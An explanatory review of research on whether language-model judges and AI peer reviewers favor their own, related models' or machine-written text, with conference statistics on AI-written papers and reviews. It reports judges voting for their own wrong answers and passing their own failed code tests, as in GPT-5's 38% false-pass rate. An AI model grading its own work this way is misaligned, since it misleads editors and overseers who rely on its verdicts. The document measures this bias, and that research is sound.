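# Do language models favor their own and other models' writing? The evidence, and what it means for AI-written science

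## What the question is and why it matters for science

Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can write text and also grade it. An LLM judge is a language model that scores or compares texts. Developers use LLM judges to rank chatbots because human raters are slower and cost more, and scientists have begun to use them to assess research. An AI reviewer is an LLM judge that reviews a scientific paper and usually rates it. The same models also write papers, so one model can be both an author and a reviewer in peer review, the process in which researchers assess a paper before a journal or conference accepts it.

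Gemini, Google's model, could draft a paper from start to finish, and a conference reviewer who is short of time could then have Gemini write the review, which might rate the paper 8 out of 10. AI systems already write and review papers. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated research system that produced 166 complete machine-learning papers in one public run. AAAI-26, a large AI conference, attached an AI review to every paper that entered full review.

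The 8 alone doesn't show whether Gemini is biased, because Gemini may give an 8 to nearly everything. The rating is biased toward the paper's author only if Gemini would have given a lower one to an equally good paper by someone else. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) describes a test in which six OpenAI models reviewed 137 manuscripts from a 2017 computational linguistics conference. Four of the models accepted nearly all of them. The other two, o3 and GPT-5, accepted about two-thirds, while the conference itself had accepted under a quarter. The manuscripts predate ChatGPT by five years, so machine authorship was not the reason the models accepted so many.

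### Three kinds of preference

That "someone else" could be another model or a human, and the answer may differ between them. Self-preference means that a judge rates its own output higher than the quality warrants, as when Gemini gives its own draft an 8 and an equally good draft by Claude a 7. Family preference is the same tendency toward the outputs of related models, usually from the same developer. Gemini would show this by giving the extra point to a draft by an older Gemini model. Source bias means that a model or search system favors machine-written text over human text with the same content, whichever model wrote it. Gemini would show this by giving the extra point to Claude's draft as well as its own, but not to the human's.

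People often confuse these claims, although they call for different remedies. A conference could avoid self-preference by using a reviewer model other than the one that wrote the paper, and family preference by using one from a different developer. Neither step would help against a source bias that all the available models share. If an experiment finds that Gemini scores Gemini's papers above equally good human ones, any of the three biases could be the cause, and the experimenter needs papers by an unrelated model to tell them apart.

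Real papers are also seldom written by a model alone. AI-generated text is written entirely by a model, while AI-assisted text has a human author who used a model, and the help can be slight. For its 2027 round, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine-learning conferences, offered authors private feedback from a Gemini-based tool before they submitted (Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues, 2026, *Making Google’s Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters*). Reviewers never see that feedback, but they may consult Gemini about a paper that was revised on Gemini's advice. It isn't obvious whether a higher score in that case would reflect favoritism or an improvement in the paper.

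### When a preference is a bias

A model that prefers its own answers when judging may be right. Strong models tend to write better answers, and people tend to choose strong models as judges, so an accurate judge will often prefer its own answers. Suppose a judge compares its answers with another model's on 100 questions and votes for itself 70 times. If its answers really are better on 70 of the questions, the total gives no sign of bias, but if they are better on only 55, quality doesn't explain the other 15 votes.

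Finding the 55 requires a verdict from outside the judge. This verdict, called a reference label, is taken as true when a judge is tested, and it can come from an answer key, human raters or models with no stake in the comparison. Even if the judge picks its own answers as often as it would if it followed the labels, that proves little, because it can wrongly favor itself on some questions and wrongly reject its own answer on just as many others. Picking its own answers more often doesn't prove self-favoritism either, because a judge that mistakes plausible wrong answers for right ones will make the same mistake with its own.

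Scientific papers don't have answer keys as arithmetic problems do, and human reviewers are a shaky substitute. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, cite a 2021 experiment at the NeurIPS conference in which the outcome depended a good deal on which reviewers a paper got. Lu, Luo and Yu (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?*, instead labeled finance papers by whether one of the top three finance journals published them within two years of their conference presentation. That label doesn't depend on the model being tested, but it is coarse (18 of 276 papers qualified) and mixes the quality of a paper with the tastes of editors.

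Results also depend on how the judge gives its verdict. In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees two texts and says which is better. This format can detect a slight bias, because even a slight bias can decide a close comparison, but a vote doesn't show how large the bias was. Pairwise comparisons also suffer from order effects, in which the judge favors a text because it comes first or because it comes second. For example, if a judge picks the first text 60% of the time regardless of content, and the experimenter always puts the judge's own answer first, the judge will appear to prefer its own writing 60% of the time. The standard control is to run every pair twice, swapping the order the second time. The order effect then helps the judge's own answer in one run and hurts it in the other, so in this example the average returns to 50%. Some researchers use that average, and others count a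 vote only when both runs agree.

In direct scoring the judge sees one text and gives it a number, as conference reviewers do. This removes order effects within a pair and shows the size of a preference in points. But models tend to use a narrow part of the scale. When Lu and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o grade their finance papers out of 100, the scores averaged 81.9 with a standard deviation of only 2.4. Giving nearly the same score to weak and strong papers is called rating compression, and it makes small biases matter. If the scores in that sample follow a bell curve, a two-point bonus would lift an average paper past roughly four-fifths of the others.

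The worry about self-grading dates from 2023. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Lianmin Zheng and colleagues called a judge's tendency to favor its own answers "self-enhancement bias", but thought they had too little data to tell whether the models had it. The same year, Ryan Koo and colleagues included it among the cognitive biases of LLM judges, under the name "egocentric bias". Both groups studied chatbot-style answers to questions. Research on scientific papers came later, when models were widely used to write and review them.

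### How much machine text peer review now handles

The best-known figure for reviews comes from ICLR 2026, which publishes its reviews. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, ran all of them through the detector made by Pangram, a company that sells AI-text detection. Baumann and colleagues report that the detector labeled 15,899 of 75,800 reviews (21%) as fully AI-generated, and Lu and colleagues note that it found signs of some AI use in more than half. Pangram has a commercial interest in the result, but Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) reports that reviews from 2022 tested as nearly all human, so the detector does not mislabel human reviews in large numbers. Because each paper gets about four reviews, the share of papers with an AI-generated review is higher than 21%. Baumann and colleagues found that 8,015 of about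 19,500 papers had at least one AI-generated review and at least one human one.

Reviewers' own admissions suggest a similar scale. ICML, another machine-learning conference, either banned its 2026 reviewers from using language models or allowed them limited help, and it randomized the assignment for a subset. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports an anonymous survey taken afterward, in which 22.5% of respondents under the ban said they had used a model anyway. Of those under the looser rule, 36.5% reported at least one use that it disallowed. Only 1,486 of more than 17,000 reviewers answered, and they may not be typical. The organizers also used watermarked PDFs to detect violations, but this flagged only about 1% of reviews. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that ICML rejected 497 papers because reviewers among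 their authors had broken the rules.

Dudík also found that the choice of rule had almost no effect on scores or decisions. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because so many reviewers ignored the ban that the two groups' behavior differed less than ICML's instructions to them. The experiment also did not compare AI-written papers with human-written ones.

For papers, the most detailed figures come from NeurIPS (2026). Its track for position papers, essays that argue a view about the field, required authors to write the text substantially themselves. The track's chairs ran the submissions through Pangram's detector, which splits a paper into windows of 250 to 350 words and flags those with an estimated probability of AI-generated text above 0.75. A paper's score is the share of its windows that are flagged. The chairs compared their track with the evaluations and datasets track, and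 with 159 papers that FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, accepted in 2022, before ChatGPT's release. None of the FAccT papers scored 50% or higher.

| Papers | Number | Score of 50% or more | Score of 90% or more | Score of 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS position papers, 2025 | 536 | 28.5% | 11.9% | 8.2% |
| NeurIPS position papers, 2026 | 971 | 70.5% | 42.7% | 28.2% |
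| NeurIPS datasets track, 2025 | 996 | 5.6% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| NeurIPS datasets track, 2026 | 996 | 43.7% | 9.3% | 2.1% |

A paper can score 100% even if a model did not write every word, because the detector can flag a whole window based on part of its text. When the chairs shrank the windows to about 100 words, the share of position papers scoring 90% or more fell from 42.7% to 12.7%. With the smaller windows, the detector also misses more model-written text, and three of the ten papers that the chairs had ChatGPT write in full scored below 90%. In spot tests on ten human passages, the detector did not flag copy-editing or completions in which a model supplied a fifth of the text or less. The chairs rejected 178 submissions (18.4%) without review and, for 123 more, asked the authors to document their own part in the writing. Position papers are an extreme case, as the datasets rows show,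 but the rise from 2025 to 2026 appears in both tracks.

These figures allow a rough guess at how often the opening example occurs. Plagiarism Today reports that 9% of ICLR 2026 papers were more than half AI text. If AI reviews were spread randomly across papers, about 2% of that conference's reviews, some 1,400, were AI reviews of mostly AI-written papers. Using the 43.7% that NeurIPS measured in its 2026 datasets track instead gives 9%. The calculation combines numbers from different venues and doesn't show whether the same model wrote both the paper and its review.

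There is less evidence outside computer science, but it points the same way. Submissions to the management journal *Organization Science* rose 42% after ChatGPT's release. Lu and colleagues report that the journal's editors attribute nearly all of the increase to heavily AI-written manuscripts, while Wang and colleagues, describing the same analysis of 6,957 submissions, say "much of" it. The analysis covers only one journal, relies on a commercial detector and makes a before-and-after comparison. Researchers disagree about how much AI raises an individual's output. Wang and colleagues describe an estimate that authors who adopt AI produce 36% to 60% more preprints, and a rebuttal showing that the same method produces such a rise in simulations where AI has no effect. The method dates adoption from an author's first flagged paper, and authors whose output is already rising are more likely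 to be flagged.

The latest rounds are even larger. ICLR (2026) counted 19,525 valid submissions for its 2026 conference, and Hiemstra (2026) gave a round, unofficial figure of 60,000 for 2027 in a social media post. That total came despite new limits of 20 papers per author, or one per author when nobody on the team is qualified to review. In explaining the limits, ICLR's program chairs wrote that much of the field's growth came before AI tools were capable enough to matter, and that the tools now let people produce "paper-shaped objects" whose claims they cannot check. ICLR scheduled the release of the 2027 reviews for November 5, 2026, and running a detector on them would show whether the 21% has changed.

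Conferences and journals have set conflicting rules on the use of AI in peer review. ISCA's *Guidelines for Use of Generative AI Tools*, for a computer architecture conference, forbid reviewers to use such tools at all, chiefly to protect confidential manuscripts. Lu and colleagues' comparison of policies found that the journal *Contemporary Accounting Research* bars referees from using them even to polish a finished report. The looser of the two rules in ICML's *LLM Policy* lets reviewers use a model to understand the paper and polish the review, but not ask it about the paper's strengths and weaknesses. QIP's *Policy for AI in Reviewing*, for a 2027 quantum information conference, lets reviewers use AI if they disclose it and still judge the paper themselves. Some venues supply the AI themselves. AAAI-26 provided AI reviews without scores, and NeurIPS 2026 is testing an assistant that helps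 reviewers analyze a submission but doesn't write the review.

Disclosure rules work only if authors follow them and editors enforce them. In *Editors Should Reject Bad AI-Written Academic Articles Because They're Bad*, Munger (2026) reports being asked three times in two months to review papers that he judged, from their style, to be largely or substantially AI-written. All three journals required authors to disclose AI use, none of the papers did so fully, and the editors declined to intervene. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* requires authors to describe their use of AI in a dedicated section of the paper. Its *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* requires reviewers who use a model to submit the assessment they wrote beforehand and their exchanges with the model. If people comply, the chairs will have, for the same paper, a reviewer's opinion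 from before and after using a model, and a statement of how far a model wrote the paper.

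## Tests of whether a model prefers its own wrong answers

A script can check the answers to math problems, programming exercises and multiple-choice questions, so a study that uses them doesn't have to rely on anyone's opinion of quality. The researcher has two models answer the same questions and keeps only the questions that exactly one of them got right, because the answer key can't be used to choose between two right answers or two wrong ones. One of the two models then judges which answer to each question is better. Picking its own answer is justified when that answer is correct, but not when the other model's is.

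Each judge then has two rates. The earned rate is how often it votes for itself when its answer really is the better one, and the unearned rate is how often it does so when its answer is worse. A perfect judge would score 100% and 0%. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, define the overall bias as the share of votes a judge gives itself minus the share it deserves, and break it down as follows:

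bias = (1 − accuracy) × unearned self-vote rate − accuracy × (1 − earned self-vote rate)

Accuracy here is the share of comparisons that the judge's own answer should win. The first term is the share of all comparisons in which the judge wrongly picks its own answer, and the second is the share in which it wrongly rejects it. Suppose a judge's answer should win 70 of 100 comparisons. If the judge picks its own answer in 95% of those 70 and in 50% of the other 30, it does so correctly 66.5 times and wrongly 15 times. The total is 81.5, which is 11.5 more than it should be, and the formula gives the same excess as a share of the 100 comparisons: 0.15 − 0.035 = 0.115.

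If the earned rate in this example fell from 95% to 79%, the two terms would cancel and the bias would be almost zero, even though the judge would still pick its own answer in half of the cases it should lose. Studies with an answer key therefore usually report the unearned rate separately.

### Math, facts and code

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of this kind. The 11 judges came from three families of open models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5, Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 2. Each judge compared its own answers with those of the same seven rivals, which ranged from Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The questions came from MATH500 (500 math problems), MMLU (a sample of 1,000 multiple-choice questions about facts) and MBPP+ (short Python programs, which the researchers ran against test cases). The judges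 saw every pair in both orders and gave a verdict without writing out any reasoning. The table shows their unearned self-vote rates, averaged over the seven rivals. The number in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

| Judge | Math | Facts | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 57.5% | 53.7% | 46.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56.9% | 63.6% | 47.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 59.5% | 68.4% | 53.6% |
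| Qwen2.5 32B | 71.0% | 76.0% | 50.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 86.2% | 73.5% | 62.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32.7% | 30.1% | 44.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.5% | 48.1% | 65.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 39.4% | 52.2% | 67.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 34.3% | 73.4% | 44.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56.5% | 47.6% | 41.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 63.6% | 46.9% | 39.6% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that stronger models prefer their own wrong answers more often than weaker models do. The Qwen models fit this pattern well, but the others fit it less closely. Llama 3.3 70B prefers its wrong answers about as often as the 3B Llama does on math and code, and the larger Gemma does so slightly less often than the smaller one on facts and code.

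The 86.2% for Qwen2.5 72B also needs care, because the average counts every rival equally. This judge voted for its own wrong answer 100% of the time against the five weaker rivals, but only 53.3% of the time against GPT-4o and 50% against Mistral Small. A 72B model seldom fails a math problem that a 1B model solves, so the 100% rates must rest on few cases. The gap is even wider on factual questions, where the judge's unearned rate was 100% against Llama 3.2 1B and 20.7% against GPT-4o. A very small model can choose the right letter but explain it badly, and a judge that relies on the explanation would then prefer its own answer. If that happened, part of the unearned rate reflects the poor explanations in the rival's correct answers.

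Most of a strong model's self-votes can be deserved even when its unearned rate is high, because it makes few mistakes. When Qwen2.5 72B voted for itself in a case with one right answer, it was correct 97% of the time on math and about 85% on facts and code. Across the 11 judges, the models that answered more questions correctly also voted for themselves more (correlations of 0.77 to 0.82) and were more accurate judges overall.

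Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, found a similar pattern in reading comprehension. Five models answered multiple-choice questions about passages of around 4,200 words, gave their reasons, then judged their own answers against one another's. The strongest, DeepSeek-V3, judged that it won 73% of comparisons, when its true win rate was 66%. In the formula, its bias was 0.07, and since it lost 34% of comparisons, its unearned rate must have been at least 21%. The weaker models underrated themselves. The three larger judges were more accurate overall, but their accuracy fell most when their own answer was wrong.

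Chen and colleagues had five of the judges write out a chain of reasoning before giving a verdict. The unearned rate fell for all five on all three tasks, though the size of the drop varied a lot. Llama 3.1 8B's rate fell from 65.4% to 21.1% on code, while Llama 3.3 70B's fell only from 73.4% to 68.5% on facts. The judges and the answers stayed the same, so the reasoning probably caused the drop.

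The researchers also tested five models that DeepSeek had trained to reason at length. Their rates were mostly lower still, down to 5.4% for the 32B version on code. This comparison is weaker evidence because these models graded their own answers, so both the judge and the mistakes it had to catch were different.

### Open-ended tasks

Most writing, including most of a scientific paper, has no answer key. *Beyond the Surface*, by a separate team (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), used the majority verdict of three uninvolved models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3) as a substitute. Its DBG score is the win rate a judge gives its own answers minus the win rate the three models give those same answers. The team applied it to 500 items from each of three sets, which contained general instructions, questions that test truthfulness, and German news to translate into English.

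The comparison of Qwen2.5 72B's and Llama 3.1 70B's answers to the general instructions shows why the subtraction matters. Qwen slightly underrated its own answers, giving them 52.3% of the wins when the three models gave them 54.5%. Llama gave its own answers 50% and the three models gave them 45.5%, so its DBG score is 4.5 points. Without the subtraction, Qwen would seem to favor itself slightly and Llama would seem neutral.

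On this measure the larger models come out less biased, which seems to contradict the Qwen results on math, but the formula can explain the difference. Against Llama 3.1 70B, the smallest Qwen2.5 model (0.5B) had a DBG score of 41.7 points and the 14B model had 2.1. A tiny model that deserved to win 5% of its comparisons and judged by flipping a coin would have earned and unearned rates of 50%. Its bias would be 0.475 − 0.025 = 0.45, even though it had no preference for itself. The 0.5B model seems close to this case, since Roytburg and colleagues, working with the same data, put its unearned rate at 49.8%. A strong model that deserved to win 95% of the time, with an earned rate of 98% and an unearned rate of 86%, would have a bias of only 0.043 − 0.019 = 0.024. A larger model can therefore be more likely to prefer its own answer when it is wrong and still have a smaller total bias, because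 it is wrong less often.

*Beyond the Surface* checked its reference labels by having people compare 100 pairs of answers from two Llama models. The people gave the larger model 63% of the wins, and the three models behind the labels gave it 66%. But the people and the labeling models agreed on only 74% of individual pairs, so a human reader may have sided with the judge on some of the votes the method counts as unearned self-votes. The three-point gap between the totals could easily be chance in a sample of 100, but it is as large as many of the biases the score is meant to detect.

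The method also assumes that the reference models' own biases are small or cancel out, and it fails if they share the judge's bias. Suppose human readers find two models' answers equally good, but language models favor the tidy lists that one of them writes. The reference models give that model 60% of the wins, and it gives itself 65%. The DBG score is 5 points when the true bias is 15, because the method counts the reference models' preference for lists as a difference in quality. Conversely, if the reference models underrate a style that human readers don't mind, a fair judge that writes in that style will look biased. The problem is worst for comparisons between human and machine text. If every model prefers machine text, the reference models will label it as better, and a judge with the same bias will get a score of zero.

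Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, compared only answers of roughly equal quality. They had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score 20 other models' answers to 100 questions, and paired answers whose average scores differed by at most a quarter of a point out of ten. Using the same 20 models as judges, they measured how often each chose its own answer whichever answer came first, and subtracted a baseline rate at which it chose a designated answer when both came from other models. Eight judges favored themselves, nine favored others, and three showed almost no preference. At the extremes, Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat chose itself 74% of the time against a baseline of 43%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose itself 19% of the time against a baseline of 42%.

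This design has two weaknesses. First, the baseline counts each pair of other models' answers in both directions, so it comes to about half the share of pairs on which the judge gives a consistent verdict. This corrects for order effects but not for a judge's general tastes, although the paper says it removes those too. A judge that likes long answers and also writes them will still appear to favor itself. Second, Google makes both Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the reference models, and two of the judges that favored themselves, Gemma 3 12B and 27B. If Gemini overrates Gemma's answers, some of the supposedly equal pairs aren't equal, and the true preference is larger than the measured one.

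*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, compares the rank a judge gives its own answer with the rank outside judges give the same answer. In its test with single questions, every judge ranked its own answers more favorably than the outside judges did. This included Qwen, whose answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgments, so a model can overrate its own answers without ranking them first.

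### Grading one requirement at a time

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested whether 12 judges, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, still favor their own answers when they grade with a rubric. The judge sees one answer and one requirement, such as "no commas", and says whether the answer meets it. Part of the study used requirements that a program can check: the instructions in 541 prompts, and 5,685 tests for 177 programming problems. The researchers counted how often a judge passed an answer that had failed one of these requirements. The table gives these false passes on the programming problems for seven of the judges.

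| Judge | Its own failed tests | Failed tests of models from other families | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.2 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% | 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.0% | 22.3% | 1.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52.3% | 50.9% | 1.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.8 |

The preference persists in some judges but not all. GPT-5 is the most striking case because it was also the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct. It failed only 337 tests itself, so wrongly passing its own answers on 128 of them had little effect on its overall accuracy.

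A ratio of 20 overstates the favoritism, because a strong model's bugs are harder to spot than a weak model's. GPT-oss-120B, an open model also made by OpenAI, gave false passes to GPT-5's code at nine times the rate for unrelated models, which is more than it gave its own. It may favor models from the same developer, or GPT-5's bugs may be subtle. Pombal and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on tests that both GPT-5 and one other strong model had failed. GPT-5's ratio was then 5.5 against Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7.1 against GPT-oss-120B and 12.3 against Qwen3 235B. Each figure is based on fewer than 250 tests and has a wide margin of error, but even the lower bounds are above 3, so a large part of the gap remains after accounting for difficulty.

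The results for following instructions are much weaker. Eleven of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, but only two of those ratios were statistically significant. GPT-5 passed 7 of the 32 instructions it had failed, or 22%, compared with 15% for other models. The researchers also had the open models judge in other formats on the same prompts. Pairwise comparison produced a clearly larger bias than the rubric, while giving each answer a single overall score produced about as much bias as the rubric. Conference reviewers rate papers one at a time, so the bias in peer review may be smaller than the pairwise results suggest.

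More reasoning did not help here. GPT-5's ratio for following instructions was 1.7 at low reasoning effort and 1.6 at high effort, and Claude Sonnet's was 1.6 at both. This doesn't directly contradict the earlier result, because Chen and colleagues compared some reasoning with none. But *Beyond the Surface* also found no consistent benefit. An ordinary 32B Qwen model had a DBG score of 2.6 points. Two other versions were trained to reason, and the one DeepSeek trained had a score of 4.8, while the other had 0.6. So a conference shouldn't assume that a reasoning model is a neutral reviewer.

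For requirements without a checkable answer, Pombal and colleagues used HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with human-written criteria, some about matters like tone. The reference label was the majority vote of five models, one from each family. After correcting for each judge's general leniency, GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 extra points out of 100, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave itself 1.5. Llama 4 Maverick was close to zero, and Gemma 3 12B took 2.1 points off its own score. Gemma 3 4B gave itself the largest bonus, 10.9 points. Rating compression can raise the scores of weak models, but it doesn't explain this bonus, because the same judge gave fewer than two extra points to each of two even weaker Llama models.

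HealthBench also shows shared bias in practice. The five reference models included one from every judge's family, so the researchers recalculated the labels without the judge's relatives. GPT-5's ratio rose from 1.54 to 1.67, and GPT-oss-120B's rose from an apparently fair 1.00 to 1.26. This correction doesn't remove errors that unrelated models share. On requirements that all 12 models had failed, where every pass is a mistake, the five reference models still passed the same failures more often than chance would predict. A majority vote of five judges from different families reduced the ratio for GPT-5's code from 20 to 4, which is still above 1.

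### Why a wrong vote may not be favoritism

An unearned self-vote doesn't show that the judge would have voted differently if another model had written the same answer. The unearned rate counts only problems the judge failed to solve, so they are the ones it is least equipped to grade. Roytburg and colleagues compare the judge to a student who can't solve a problem and then sees it again as a multiple-choice question. The student may guess, or pick the option that sounds better. A judge that guesses between two answers will choose its own about half the time, and many of the rates in Chen and colleagues' table are close to half.

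Rates well above half don't show that a model prefers an answer because it wrote it, either. A model that wrongly gets 17 for a sum is likely to get 17 again when it grades the problem, and it will then prefer whichever solution ends in 17, no matter who wrote it. Mahbub and Feng call this "shared belief" and argue that no one could remove it completely without separating a judge's verdicts from its beliefs about what is correct. It could also explain why larger models prefer their own wrong answers more often, if they make the same error every time on the few problems they get wrong.

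Gemini, as a reviewer, might pass a flawed derivation that Gemini wrote either because it favors its own writing or because it makes the same error again. The immediate harm to an editor is the same. A reviewer model from another company would prevent favoritism toward Gemini's writing, but it would help with a shared error only if it didn't make that error too. To tell the two causes apart, a researcher has to show the judge a different model's wrong answer to the same problem and see whether the judge votes for that answer just as often. When Roytburg and colleagues made that comparison, most, but not all, of the apparent self-preference disappeared.

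## How much self-preference remains against a control group

Roytburg and colleagues start with comparisons that the judge's own answer should lose. Suppose Qwen is the judge and picks its own wrong answer over GPT-4o's right one. The researchers replace Qwen's answer with a wrong one from another model, such as Gemma, and have Qwen judge again. Gemma's answer is a matched control because it is also wrong and is compared with the same GPT-4o answer, but Qwen didn't write it.

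The part of the self-vote that the control doesn't explain is

remainder = P(vote for own wrong answer) − P(vote for the substitute's wrong answer)

A language model assigns a probability to each word it might write next, so the researchers can measure how strongly the judge favored each vote. They average over both orders of the two answers. If several other models got the question wrong, the researchers average over those models as well, which leaves one remainder per question. A paired t-test then divides the mean remainder by its standard error (the standard deviation of the remainders divided by the square root of their number). The larger the result, the less likely chance alone would produce a mean that far above zero. The test compares votes on the same question, so a question's difficulty alone doesn't count as favoritism.

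On the factual questions of MMLU, Qwen2.5 72B preferred its own wrong answer 62.0% of the time and the substitute models' wrong answers 42.7% of the time, which leaves 19.3 points of self-preference. The original test gave a higher rate of unearned self-preference for this judge, 73.5%, at least partly because it weighted every rival equally.

The control also helps explain the rates near 100% against very small rivals. When Llama 3.2 1B had the right answer, Qwen voted for its own wrong answer 99.6% of the time, but it also voted for the substitutes' wrong answers 87.4% of the time. Most of the 99.6% therefore came from something unconvincing in the small model's correct answers. The remaining 12.2 points are close to the 11.7 that remained against GPT-4o, where Qwen's unearned rate was only 30.9%.

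The results vary widely between judges and tasks, as this selection shows.

| Judge and task | Votes for own losing answer | Votes for substitutes | Remainder (points) | Losing answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B, math | 54.1% | 34.1% | +20.0 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, facts | 62.0% | 42.7% | +19.3 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, code | 25.8% | 15.5% | +10.3 | 45 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, math | 21.4% | 25.2% | −3.8 | 50 |
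| Llama 3.3 70B, facts | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 | 58 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, facts | 18.7% | 31.3% | −12.6 | 210 |
| Gemma 2 9B, general instructions | 43.5% | 20.6% | +22.9 | 324 |
| GPT-4, CNN/DailyMail news summaries | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 | 59 |
| GPT-4, XSum news summaries | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 | 104 |

GPT-4 voted for its own losing summaries about half the time, or about as often as if it were guessing, and for the substitutes' losing summaries even more often. This doesn't prove that GPT-4 is biased against itself. Summaries have no answer key, so GPT-5 decided which ones lost. The substitutes came from newer models (Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hermes 3 405B), and if their summaries lost more narrowly, GPT-4 was right to vote for them more often. GPT-5 might also favor summaries by GPT-4, an older model from the same family, in which case the GPT-4 summaries that still lost would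 tend to be poor.

Roytburg and colleagues report that 10.4% of the self-preference measured across 37,448 comparisons exceeded the control. The 54 combinations of judge and task in their main table give a similar share. On average, judges voted for their own losing answer 39.5% of the time, and 2.9 percentage points of that, or about 7%, exceeded the control. Leaving out the four results for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on news summaries raises the share to 12%.

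Some judges have large preferences, but the average is small because negative remainders offset positive ones. The remainder was zero or negative in 21 of the 54 cases and significantly above zero in 28. If no judge had a preference, about three of the 54 tests would be significant by chance. Of the 28 significant results, 20 had p-values below 0.001. On factual questions, the remainder also grew with model size, from 2.8 points for the 3B Qwen to 19.3 for the 72B Qwen, and from −12.6 for the 3B Llama to 23.3 for Llama 3.3 70B. It did not rise steadily with size on math or code.

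### How well the substitutes match

The basic control doesn't rule out that judges favor their own answers because they agree with the conclusion, since the substitute may have reached a different wrong answer. The researchers repeated the test using only substitutes with the same wrong answer as the judge. The baseline figures in this check differ from those in the main table, so the changes are more informative than the levels. Averaged over math, facts and code, the remaining self-preference fell from 12.8 to 7.9 points for Qwen2.5 72B, hardly changed for Qwen2.5 32B (11.6 to 11.8) and rose for Llama 3.3 70B (4.4 to 13.5). With standard errors of about 2.5 points, all three stayed clearly above zero, so agreement with the conclusion doesn't fully explain why these judges prefer their own answers.

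A strong model's mistakes may also be more convincing than a weak model's. Most substitutes for a 72B judge are weaker models, so part of the judge's remaining self-preference could reflect better-written mistakes. When the researchers kept only the two substitutes closest to the judge in accuracy, the remaining self-preference fell to 7.9 points for Qwen2.5 72B, 3.9 for Qwen2.5 32B and 2.1 for Llama 3.3 70B. The standard errors were between 3 and 4 points, so only the Qwen2.5 72B result is distinguishable from zero, and barely. This weakens the evidence that larger models favor themselves more.

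Using related models as substitutes causes a different problem, because the subtraction then also removes the judge's preference for its own model family. Suppose a Qwen judge gives 10 extra points to any Qwen model's answer and another 5 to its own. The remainder is 15 points with unrelated substitutes but only 5 with other Qwen models. Roytburg and colleagues allow related substitutes. When they reran the analysis without them, the average remainder rose from 2.0 to 2.3 points, so related substitutes don't explain why so little self-preference was left. The change could still be larger for judges with many relatives in the study, such as the Qwen models.

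### Reasoning before the verdict

In the original tests, judges voted for their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned before giving a verdict. Roytburg and colleagues repeated this comparison with the control, using five judges on three tasks. The paper's text describes inconsistent effects and a rise on factual questions, but its tables show that the remaining self-preference was lower with reasoning in 11 of the 15 judge-task pairs, including all five on factual questions. Averaged over the five judges, it fell from 12.8 to 2.7 points on factual questions and from 4.8 to 2.1 on code, but rose from 2.1 to 8.5 on math.

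The rise on math comes mostly from two judges, Qwen2.5 7B and 14B. For each, the self-preference that remains without reasoning was measured on fewer than 30 wrong answers. The tests with reasoning used many more examples (122 instead of 28 for the 14B model on math), so the results don't cover the same cases. Reasoning probably reduces self-preference on some tasks, but a fair test would compare judging with and without reasoning on the same questions.

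### Comparing judges on the same answer

A matched control needs another answer that is equally bad, which is hard to find for essays or papers. Another option is to keep the answer and change the judge. If Claude and GPT-4o both score an answer by GPT-4o, the answer's quality is the same for both, so any difference in their scores comes from their standards.

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, turned this idea into a regression. Nine models answered 596 prompts and scored all the answers on six qualities, such as completeness and faithfulness to the source. Three trained people scored the same answers. Leaving out a constant for each quality, the model is

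judge's score = leniency + slope × human score + self bonus + family bonus + error

Leniency is how generous a judge is to everyone, and the slope measures how closely its scores follow the human ones. The self bonus applies only to the judge's own answers, and the family bonus only to answers by other models in its family. In the paper's example, the slope is 0.8, the self bonus is 0.25 and leniency is zero. If people score the judge's answer and another model's answer at 0.5 each, the judge gives 0.65 to its own and 0.40 to the other.

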